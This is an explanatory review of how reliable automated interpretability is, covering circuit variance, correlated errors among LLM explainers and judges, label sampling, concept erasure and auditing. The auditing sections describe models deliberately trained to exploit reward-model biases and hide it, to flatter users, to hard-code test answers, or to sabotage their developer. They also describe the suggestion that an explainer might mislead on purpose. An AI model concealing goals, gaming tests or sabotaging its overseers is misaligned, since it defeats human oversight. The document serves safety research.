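The researchers measured S exactly for every edge on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, and found that the same edge's effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. Approximations such as edge attribution patching (EAP) add to this variation. The decision to keep or drop each edge then magnifies small differences. Suppose an edge's effect has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and the search keeps edges that average above 0.04 over 100 prompts. The standard error is 0.02, so the search keeps the edge in about 69% of samples. If a circuit consisted only of such edges, two independent samples would give circuits with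 an intersection over union of about 0.53.

The researchers drew 100 resampled datasets for each task, reworded prompts and changed the search settings. They report that circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. They recommend publishing a measure of stability with every circuit.

Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares its new method, CEAP, with EAP-IG. Across three tasks and four models, resampling changed CEAP's circuits less than or about as much as EAP-IG's, and both methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

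However, some of the variation is real. The same paper finds that different prompt templates (sentence patterns for the same task) activate different circuits. A search over mixed templates therefore returns a blend that depends on how many prompts use each template, so "the IOI circuit" may be several circuits.

### The Greater-Than task with two methods

The Greater-Than task is a useful test because people first explained it by hand. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that some MLP neurons in GPT-2 small jointly raise the scores of years after the start year and lower the scores of years before it. ACDC later found parts of the same circuit.

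*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, tests whether a newer method finds the same computation inside the MLPs. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. They made an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", chose the features that most strongly influenced the likely answers, and measured which end years each feature promoted for about 100 start years.

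As in the original analysis, the most influential features promote larger numbers. The texts that activate them most contain increasing years or quantities. But the strongest feature for the answer 18 favours end years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. The neurons in the original analysis adjusted to the start year much more clearly. A label based on the feature's top texts would probably mention increasing years, and anyone who used that label to predict the feature's effect on this task would often be wrong.

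Other features had no clear counterpart in the original account:

- One affects the answer only when the start year is 11, and promotes numbers close to 11.
- One promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the reverse of what the task requires.
- One promotes even end years when the start year is odd. It also fires before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

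Goodfire describes the overall picture as somewhat less clean than the original. The two methods may have found different parts of the same computation, or the transcoder may have divided it up differently. The comparison can't show which, because the studies also differed in other ways. Hanna, Liu and Variengien selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using one, so a feature for the start year 11 could reflect the choice of 1711. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it described and measured their effects with a technique designed for ordinary transformers, in which each neuron writes to the residual stream only once.

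The two methods agree on the broad finding that later MLPs at the final token favour larger years, but not on the rule each unit follows.

### Algorithms across training and model size

Algorithms seem more stable than the parts that carry them out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens.

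Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main "successor" head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

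To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit by hand at the end of training and divided it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and producing the answer. For each step, they measured

share = effect of disabling the heads in question / effect of disabling everything that could play the same part

Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed roughly constant and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. No step dropped out when individual heads changed roles. The shares were also high in larger models, although these used a type of head that Pythia-160M did not.

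This is the best evidence here that a mechanistic finding can hold beyond the components in which researchers first found it. But it covers one family of models from 2023, all trained on the same data, and tests only one easy task in detail. It also checks for an algorithm the researchers already had in mind. High shares show that the expected steps still matter, but a model could add another step without changing those shares much. The team warns that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

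Later work has taken up the idea but has not tested it in the same detail. Hu and colleagues cite it alongside a study by Merullo and colleagues that found similar consistency between tasks. They suggest that the stable part of a mechanism may lie above the level of single components, and recommend testing each finding under new conditions and moving to a more abstract description if the original one fails.

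### The level at which labels are written

Most machine-written explanations describe the units that change most easily. A feature's label applies to one index in one dictionary, and agents usually report on one head or MLP at a time. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 was a name mover for only part of training, but after it stopped, other heads still attended to the remaining name and copied it to the output. Agents that group components by function come closer to describing what a model does regardless of which head does it, though their scores don't measure whether the same groups would reappear after retraining.

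Whether an explanation holds in another model can depend as much on its wording as on the unit it describes. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads lower the probability of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found heads of the same type in Pythia, but there they lower the probability of the wrong name, which helps with the task. The explanation "lowers the right name" therefore fails in Pythia, while "lowers names that appear earlier and that the model already predicts strongly" holds in both models and explains why the effect differs.

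More abstract descriptions make fewer specific predictions. A researcher who knows only that some heads copy the remaining name doesn't know which head to disable. A useful record would therefore include the general claim, the components that currently implement the mechanism, and the exact model and dictionary. Labels for single features remain usable only as long as everyone works with the same published dictionary and the model doesn't change.

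Researchers could also report how likely each feature is to return, though this requires training the dictionary several times. If a feature appears in all of ten further runs, its true rate of return is at least 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The label itself may offer a clue without further training. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88. The significance of that figure depends on the mix of features in the test. In the main dictionary, stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one, so always answering "stable" would be right 84% of the time with that mix.

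Another option is to label only features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on standard tests. But some of its features became less stable during that training, which suggests that the autoencoder needs a few unstable directions to reconstruct the model's activity well.

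## How do errors add up across many findings?

Most uses of interpretability need more than one finding. An account of a circuit combines explanations of all its components, and searching a dictionary for features on a topic relies on all of its labels. The combined result can be much less reliable than a single explanation, depending on how people use the findings and whether the errors have common causes.

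### Explaining every component of a circuit

HyVE's best tag accuracy on small constructed circuits was 79%, which Khan and colleagues measured with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 79% chance of explaining any one component correctly. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so a mistake about one component makes a mistake about another no more likely. The chance that it explains all n components correctly is then

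P(all correct) = 0.79ⁿ

This is 62% for a circuit of two components, about the average on the benchmark, and 9% for ten components, the size of the largest circuit.

The 79% is generous, because it measures only whether the agent chose the right one of five tags. Independence is also unlikely. Some circuits are harder than others, and an agent that misunderstands the task will probably misread several components at once. The table compares three illustrative cases, all with an average accuracy of 79% per component:

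| How the errors are related | Both of two correct | All ten correct | Average number wrong out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62% | 9% | 2.1 |
| Half the circuits are easy (95% per component), half are hard (63%) | 65% | 30% | 2.1 |
| The agent gets a whole circuit right or a whole circuit wrong | 79% | 79% | 2.1 |

Shared causes of error make a fully correct account of a circuit more likely, but they don't reduce the total number of errors. The errors are concentrated in fewer circuits, where they are harder to notice. If an agent explains one component out of ten incorrectly, that explanation may clash with the other nine, whereas ten explanations that are wrong for the same reason may be consistent with each other.

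### Errors that explainers and scorers share

A pipeline can test each explanation with a second model and drop the ones that fail. Suppose again that 210 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, and that the second model accepts every correct one and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 832 explanations, of which 42, or about 5%, are wrong.

Now suppose that half of the wrong labels come from a mistake the scorer also makes, so it never rejects them. It then rejects only 84 wrong labels, and 126 of the 916 it accepts are wrong, or 14%. A second scorer would reduce the 42 errors in the first case to about 8. In the second case, at least 105 errors would remain no matter how many scorers the researchers added, if they all made the same mistake.

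Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

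Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

A common way to express this overlap is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

k_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 between the errors of two judges, which made its nine judges equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent ones.

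The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were less correlated, at 0.21, and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

These studies tested models on general questions and preferences, so their figures may not apply to explanations of neural networks. Feature explanations are also scored against real activations, which limits how much shared mistakes can raise the scores.

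But real activations can reveal a label's mistakes only on the texts tested. Suppose a feature that responds to "don't stop" is labeled "the word stop". If none of the texts contains "stop" in another context, the label will pass the test, whichever model is the scorer.

This limits what researchers can conclude when explainers agree. *DECODE* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three models label each feature and a consensus score measures how far their labels agree. One of the three, Llama 3.1 70B, also scores all the labels. The paper acknowledges that Llama may favour its own labels, but argues that classification tasks leave less room for this than open-ended judgements of quality. That argument is reasonable, though a classification test can still miss an error that all three labels share. If the three explainers' errors were as correlated as those of the nine judges, their agreement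 would be equivalent to that of about 1.7 independent explainers.

### Searching a million labels for a rare topic

Errors add up differently when someone searches a catalogue. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, and 100 of them concern a rare topic, such as one family of toxins. Suppose also that a labeller correctly assigns the topic to 90% of those 100 and wrongly assigns it to 0.1% of the rest.

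The search returns 90 correct labels and about 1,000 wrong ones. Only 8% of the 1,090 results are right. In general, the share of correct results is

share correct = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of features that concern the topic (0.0001 in this case), s is the share of those that the labeller finds (0.9), and f is the share of other features to which it wrongly assigns the topic (0.001).

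Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The labeller correctly judges whether a feature concerns toxins 99.9% of the time, because almost all of the million features are unrelated to toxins and it correctly labels them as unrelated. A labeller that never assigned the topic would be even more accurate, at 99.99%, but would find none of the 100 toxin features.

An f of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic. Individual labels are wrong far more often than that, though most wrong labels will be about some other topic. If 21% of labels were wrong, f would be 0.1% if just one wrong label in 210 mentioned this topic. For half of the search results to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

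The results can still serve as a shortlist, because a feature on the list is over 800 times as likely to concern the topic as one picked at random. But it would be a mistake to treat the list as a finding, for example by reporting that the model has 1,090 features about toxins.

A second test can greatly improve the list if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the list has 90 correct labels and 1,000 wrong ones, and the second test keeps 90% of the correct labels and rejects 99% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so 89% are right. But if 300 of the wrong labels come from a mistake that both tests make, the second test keeps those 300 too, and only 21% of the remaining labels are right.

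### Statistical controls for false discoveries

Other sciences have had the same problem with large searches. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. They found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

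*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random parameters. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the main directions of its activity in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. Those correlations were weak, and the researchers expected a standard correction for multiple tests to remove them.

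Other false positives are too strong for such a correction, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on many random versions of the network:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks, here 100. Probes trained to predict sentiment from each layer of the real BERT all did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random processing. A comparison with guessing would wrongly suggest that the network had computed it.

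The test also gave positive results in Pythia-160M, where probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the final layers than on random versions of those layers. The trained network had therefore added something to the geographical information in its embeddings.

Random networks are harder to use in a search through a whole dictionary. With 100 of them, p can't be lower than about 0.01. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a dictionary of 32,768 features, each feature would need a p below 0.0000015, which would take over 650,000 random networks.

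In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a less demanding control to a dictionary of that size, looking for features of Pythia-70M related to the sentiment of film reviews. Even if no features were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features and generated a synthetic copy, or "knockoff", of each. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features but carry no additional information about sentiment. A classifier then used the real features and the copies together, and each feature received the score

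W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

A feature with no connection to sentiment is as likely to lose to its copy, which gives it a negative score, as to beat it, which gives it a positive one. The number of large negative scores can therefore be used to estimate how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar set the threshold to keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%. Of the 129 features that passed, about 13 could be false.

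That guarantee depends on modelling the features' activity with a bell curve, which may be a poor fit for features that are often at zero. Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of features that failed are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A feature can fail because its connection to sentiment is too weak for the test to detect, or because it matters for something unrelated to sentiment.

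Controlling false discoveries also doesn't show what a feature does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features in four combinations of model and dictionary, and tried to predict whether each change would make the model's answer more or less likely. Where there was any effect, predictions from the statistical association between the feature and the answer were right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from gradients.

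The first range is below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably in part because the association sometimes predicts no change. This happens when a feature has an effect from earlier positions but never fires at the last token, where the researchers measured the association.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate the difference, so the overall percentages are better evidence. Someone with a list containing very few false associations could still choose the wrong feature to switch off.

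### How many labels a person has to check

Researchers can estimate the error rate of a whole catalogue by checking a random sample by hand. Assume for now that the person checking never makes a mistake. If they check n labels and find no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 300 labels without a single error would show that at most about 1% of the catalogue is wrong.

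Real samples will contain errors. To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin m, the sample needs

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

labels. If 21% of labels are wrong, it takes about 710 to measure this to within three percentage points and about 6,400 to measure it to within one. The size of the catalogue hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 710 labels are as informative about 34 million features as about 100,000.

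People who check labels make mistakes too. If they accept one in five wrong labels as correct, a true error rate of 21% will look like 17%, and checking more labels won't correct this.

A random sample provides almost no information about rare labels, even if they matter most. Of the million labels in the toxin example, 1,090 mention toxins. A random sample of 710 labels would contain none of them 46% of the time, and rarely more than two. Checking the sample could give an accurate overall error rate for the catalogue without showing that 92% of the toxin labels are wrong.

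Important labels therefore need a sample of their own. If someone checked 100 of the 1,090, they would find about eight correct ones, which would put the true share between about 4% and 15%. At a minute per label, checking the whole list would take about 18 hours.

The ten toxin features that the labeller missed are much harder to find, because they are spread among almost a million others. A random search would have to check about 260,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would be more practical to run texts about toxins through the model and check the features that fire, regardless of their labels.

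Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that makes this kind of mistake. The team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding label may still contribute. The survey recommends that researchers state how much of a model they examined and limit their claims to that part.

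### Risks and safeguards for automated interpretability

The same survey lists four risks of automating interpretability:

- **Error propagation.** An explainer can repeat the same systematic mistake on every feature it labels, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another.
- **Loss of human checks.** Automation removes people who would have contributed common sense, knowledge of the subject and scepticism.
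- **Automation bias.** Reports that look rigorous may lead researchers to trust incomplete or wrong results.
- **Feedback loops.** If developers use automated interpretability to improve models that later serve as explainers, errors can reinforce themselves. Scores may then rise without any gain in understanding.

Barez and colleagues argue that these risks exist but do not measure how often they occur. Error propagation has the most support from other work, since researchers have measured correlated errors directly, though in answers and judgements rather than in large collections of labels. There is also some evidence that human checks help, because human reviewers found problems that MechEvalAgent missed, although it found more that the reviewers missed.

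On automation bias, the survey cites research showing that models selectively report positive results and adjust their answers to what users seem to want. This is evidence about how models behave, but the claim that researchers will trust them too much is still an argument without direct evidence, as is the feedback loop. SAEVerbalizer, which learned to write labels from machine-written ones, shows how errors could pass from one explainer to the next, but its developers did not measure whether those errors grow.

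The survey also proposes safeguards, again without measuring how much they would reduce errors. One is to have experts review a random share of explanations, such as 5%, covering different kinds of features and levels of difficulty. The experts should not know whether auditors picked an explanation at random, an automated check flagged it, or it has already passed other tests. A reviewer who knows that an explanation has passed may look at it less carefully.

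A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose how many labels to check. For a dictionary of 34 million features, 5% would be 1.7 million labels, or about 14 years of full-time work at a minute each. For the 163 components in the benchmark from Khan and colleagues, 5% would be eight, too few to estimate an error rate.

Another safeguard is to generate each explanation several times, with different settings or models, and review any whose versions disagree. Agreement is less informative than disagreement because models share some errors. The survey therefore also recommends testing some explanations with interventions such as activation patching, which can expose a mistake even if every explainer made it.

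The pipeline should report a confidence level for each explanation. Its developers should test it on mechanisms whose explanations are already known and publish estimated error rates with its findings. Auditors could also build features designed to fool the pipeline and see whether it catches them. An explainer might mislead on purpose, and its errors could then be concentrated where the checks are weakest.

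For safety-relevant uses, Barez and colleagues want regulators to treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed a human or causal check. They also want earlier findings reassessed whenever the pipeline improves or the model receives further training. A sample of labels is enough to reassess the overall error rate. If that rate is around 21%, comparing 710 labels from before the change with 710 from after it would reliably detect a rise or fall of more than about six percentage points. The rare labels would need separate new samples.

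## What have large collections of machine-written findings been used for?

A collection with many errors can still be useful if people can check its findings. Researchers have used feature labels, auditing agents and tools that describe a model's activity to look for hidden behaviour, predict responses, remove knowledge and correct mistakes. Most of these tasks can also be done with simpler methods, such as questioning the model or training a small classifier, so the value of the internal evidence depends on how much it adds to them.

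### Finding behaviour that researchers have hidden

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a problem and other teams try to identify it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which presents a larger test of the same kind.

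People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an agent that could play it repeatedly using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often. The agent then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water.

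The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain that gain, since four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its agent's success in auditing an altered model. This is some of the best evidence that interpretability tools can help an audit, but it comes from a single model, which Anthropic also used while developing the agent. It also doesn't show how much searching feature labels contributed. Another Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts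 it flagged.

AuditBench tests more models and compares the tools one at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if at least one was correct.

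With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many openings, which the altered model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three requires access to the altered model's internal activity, and two build on techniques from the 2025 game.

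Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four kinds of model. The agent received labels for the most active features on 50 general prompts, after a filter had removed tokens whose features had no common theme. The labels clearly helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of the model with this bias, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using chat with labels, and 15 using either of two prompting tools.

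Useful labels did not always help the agents. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The agents saw relevant labels for it, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool supplies relevant evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. A more capable agent might use the same labels better.

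*Pando* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this type for not limiting how many questions an auditor can ask the model, which makes it hard to isolate what the internal tools contribute. This may explain some of the weak results for labels, but not all. Chat alone failed in almost two-thirds of AuditBench runs, so a better tool had many chances to help.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This is a practical success for auditing agents, but the three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage.

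### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internal activity. Narrow extra training can leave traces there, so a tool may reveal the behaviour by reporting a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt already. *Would this change your answer?* gives this difference as a likely reason why tools that succeeded in auditing games, where the behaviour is planted, gave no clear gain in its own test.

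In one of the test's examples, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the CHIVE agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names probably caused it.

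Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

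| Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With the 15 most active features at each chosen token, labelled by Neuronpedia | 0.812 |
| With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at each chosen token | 0.808 |

GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and feature labels lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC from 0.793 to 0.746. Changing the number of tokens or tool calls made no difference, nor did having another model search overnight for better instructions.

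The labels changed Opus's answer on 13% of the claims where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it did not. About three-quarters of these changes were towards predicting no effect, which improved its answers on false claims and worsened them on true ones.

One reason may be that the tools describe what is present but not what depends on what. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for any statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and found one for only three of 479 true claims. Ordinary feature labels also don't describe what would happen if part of the prompt changed.

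A plausible description can even mislead. In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without them, it had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and had answered correctly.

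In the test, agents could read Gemma's activity but not change it, because an agent able to intervene could approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore measured how useful labels and descriptions are as evidence, not how useful activation patching or other internal experiments would be.

### Using labels to form hypotheses

People often defend such tools because they suggest ideas that researchers can then test by other means, as in the bottled-water example. A wrong suggestion does little harm if it is easy to test.

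Karvonen and colleagues question how often researchers need this help. They examined four cases from a paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses. Across all four cases, both models included the published cause among their first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts.

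Neither model could have learned the answers from the paper, which came out after their training data ended. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Someone must also work out which of the five guesses is right, and Karvonen and colleagues call this an important skill to improve.

AuditBench seems to show the opposite, since its agents often saw relevant evidence and still did not think of the right hypothesis. But Karvonen and colleagues looked for the cause of a behaviour that someone had already noticed, while the AuditBench agents did not know what the behaviour was. Labels are more likely to help when the behaviour is unknown, because they can draw attention to a topic that the auditor would not have raised. The regulation example is the clearest case, although prompting tools did better there too.

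Public collections let people use labels they could not have produced themselves. On Neuronpedia, researchers can also test a feature on their own prompts or change its strength while a model generates text, which lets them investigate labels they doubt.

More investigation does not necessarily produce a higher-scoring label. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked expert researchers to explain features using Neuronpedia, with both prompt testing and steering. The experts' explanations scored 58%, compared with 82% for an agent that ran its own experiments and 84% for Delphi, an automated labelling pipeline. They treat this as weak evidence of a ceiling on what the scores can measure. It could also mean that the scoring method gives higher scores to the kind of label that pipelines write, or that the experts did the job badly.

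### Removing a concept from a model

Features can also guide changes to a model. For example, a developer might want a chatbot for children to know nothing about guns. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, which uses a dictionary of features to find where an MLP stores a concept and then edits those parameters to remove the concept.

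PISCES first applies VocabProj to every feature and selects those whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens relate to the concept. A person then inspects the selection and removes unsuitable features. The next step uses the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is neuron i's activation and vᵢ is the vector that it adds to the output. PISCES runs each vᵢ through the sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly it contains each selected feature f. If that strength is mᵢ and the highest strength for f in any vector of the layer is m̂, the edit is

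if mᵢ ≥ τ · m̂, replace mᵢ with −μ · m̂

The researcher chooses τ, which sets how many vectors to edit, and μ, which sets how strongly to edit them. Suppose m̂ is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1. A vector with a strength of 3 would have it changed to −4, while one with a strength of 1 would stay the same. PISCES then reconstructs the edited vectors and puts them back in the model.

The researchers removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two models. They compared PISCES with methods that edit facts or retrain parts of the model, and tried 100 settings of each method for each concept. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the original model's accuracy:

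| Method | Gemma 2 2B: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Gemma: concept after retraining | Llama 3.1 8B: concept | Llama: similar topics | Llama: concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

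Lower scores on the concept and higher scores on similar topics are better. The retraining columns show how much knowledge returned after the researchers trained the edited model on texts that discussed the concept but did not contain the test answers.

On Llama, PISCES removed barely more knowledge than RMU, which uses no dictionary. The difference between 7.7% and 8.3% is much smaller than the uncertainty of about three points in each figure. PISCES had a much clearer advantage after retraining. Its models recovered 65.4% of their original accuracy, compared with 93.2% for RMU's, but that is still much of the supposedly erased knowledge.

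*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later tested PISCES on eight concepts. Accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.5% for Gemma and 5.3% for Llama after PISCES, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% after RMU. Another method, CRISP, scored 2.5% and 5.5%. The researchers had tuned the settings on multiple-choice questions, which may have disadvantaged PISCES because it aims to stop a model from generating text about a concept. The comparison still supports the earlier finding that PISCES and RMU remove about the same amount at first.

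PISCES worked better when the dictionary had good features for the concept. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, the more closely the features matched the concept, the lower the model's accuracy on it tended to be after removal (a correlation of −0.72). Golf and baseball had clear features, but uranium did not. A feature for sports in general would be a poor match for baseball, because removing it could damage knowledge of other sports. An overly broad label would therefore cause practical problems, although PISCES reduces that risk by having a person check the features.

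Researchers can also reuse feature descriptions. VocabProj runs only once per model, so by Gur-Arieh and colleagues' estimate, removing ten concepts with PISCES takes about as much computation as removing one. RMU needs ten times as much computation for ten concepts as for one, which for Gemma is 56 times what PISCES needs. The estimate leaves out the computation used to train the autoencoders, so the saving depends on someone having already trained and published them.

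### Classifying and steering without a dictionary

Researchers who already know what they want to detect can train a probe on labelled examples instead of searching a dictionary for a suitable feature. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried both on an agent that uses websites. At each step, the agent had to pick an action from a list, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type in a search box that the page didn't have.

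A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, predicted these invented actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Existing sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that explained the errors. They were trained on ordinary text, which may contain little that resembles an agent navigating a website.

The researchers also used the probe to correct the agent. Steering the model's activity along the probe's direction fixed 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. In 1,000 actions with the same error rate, that would fix about 277 and spoil about 47. Interventions on attention heads and MLPs fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions.

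The researchers defined an invented action as one not on the list, so a short program could detect the same errors even more simply by checking each action against the list. It could then prompt the agent to try again. The probe has the advantage of working before the agent writes an action, and it might help identify the cause of the error. But it lost much of its steering effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it did not provide a stable explanation of the error.

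Dictionary features have also done poorly in other comparisons. Aghzal and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as evidence that autoencoders perform worse when the data changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that steering with autoencoder features makes a model's text less coherent. Partly for this reason, PISCES edits a limited set of parameters instead of changing activity every time the model runs.

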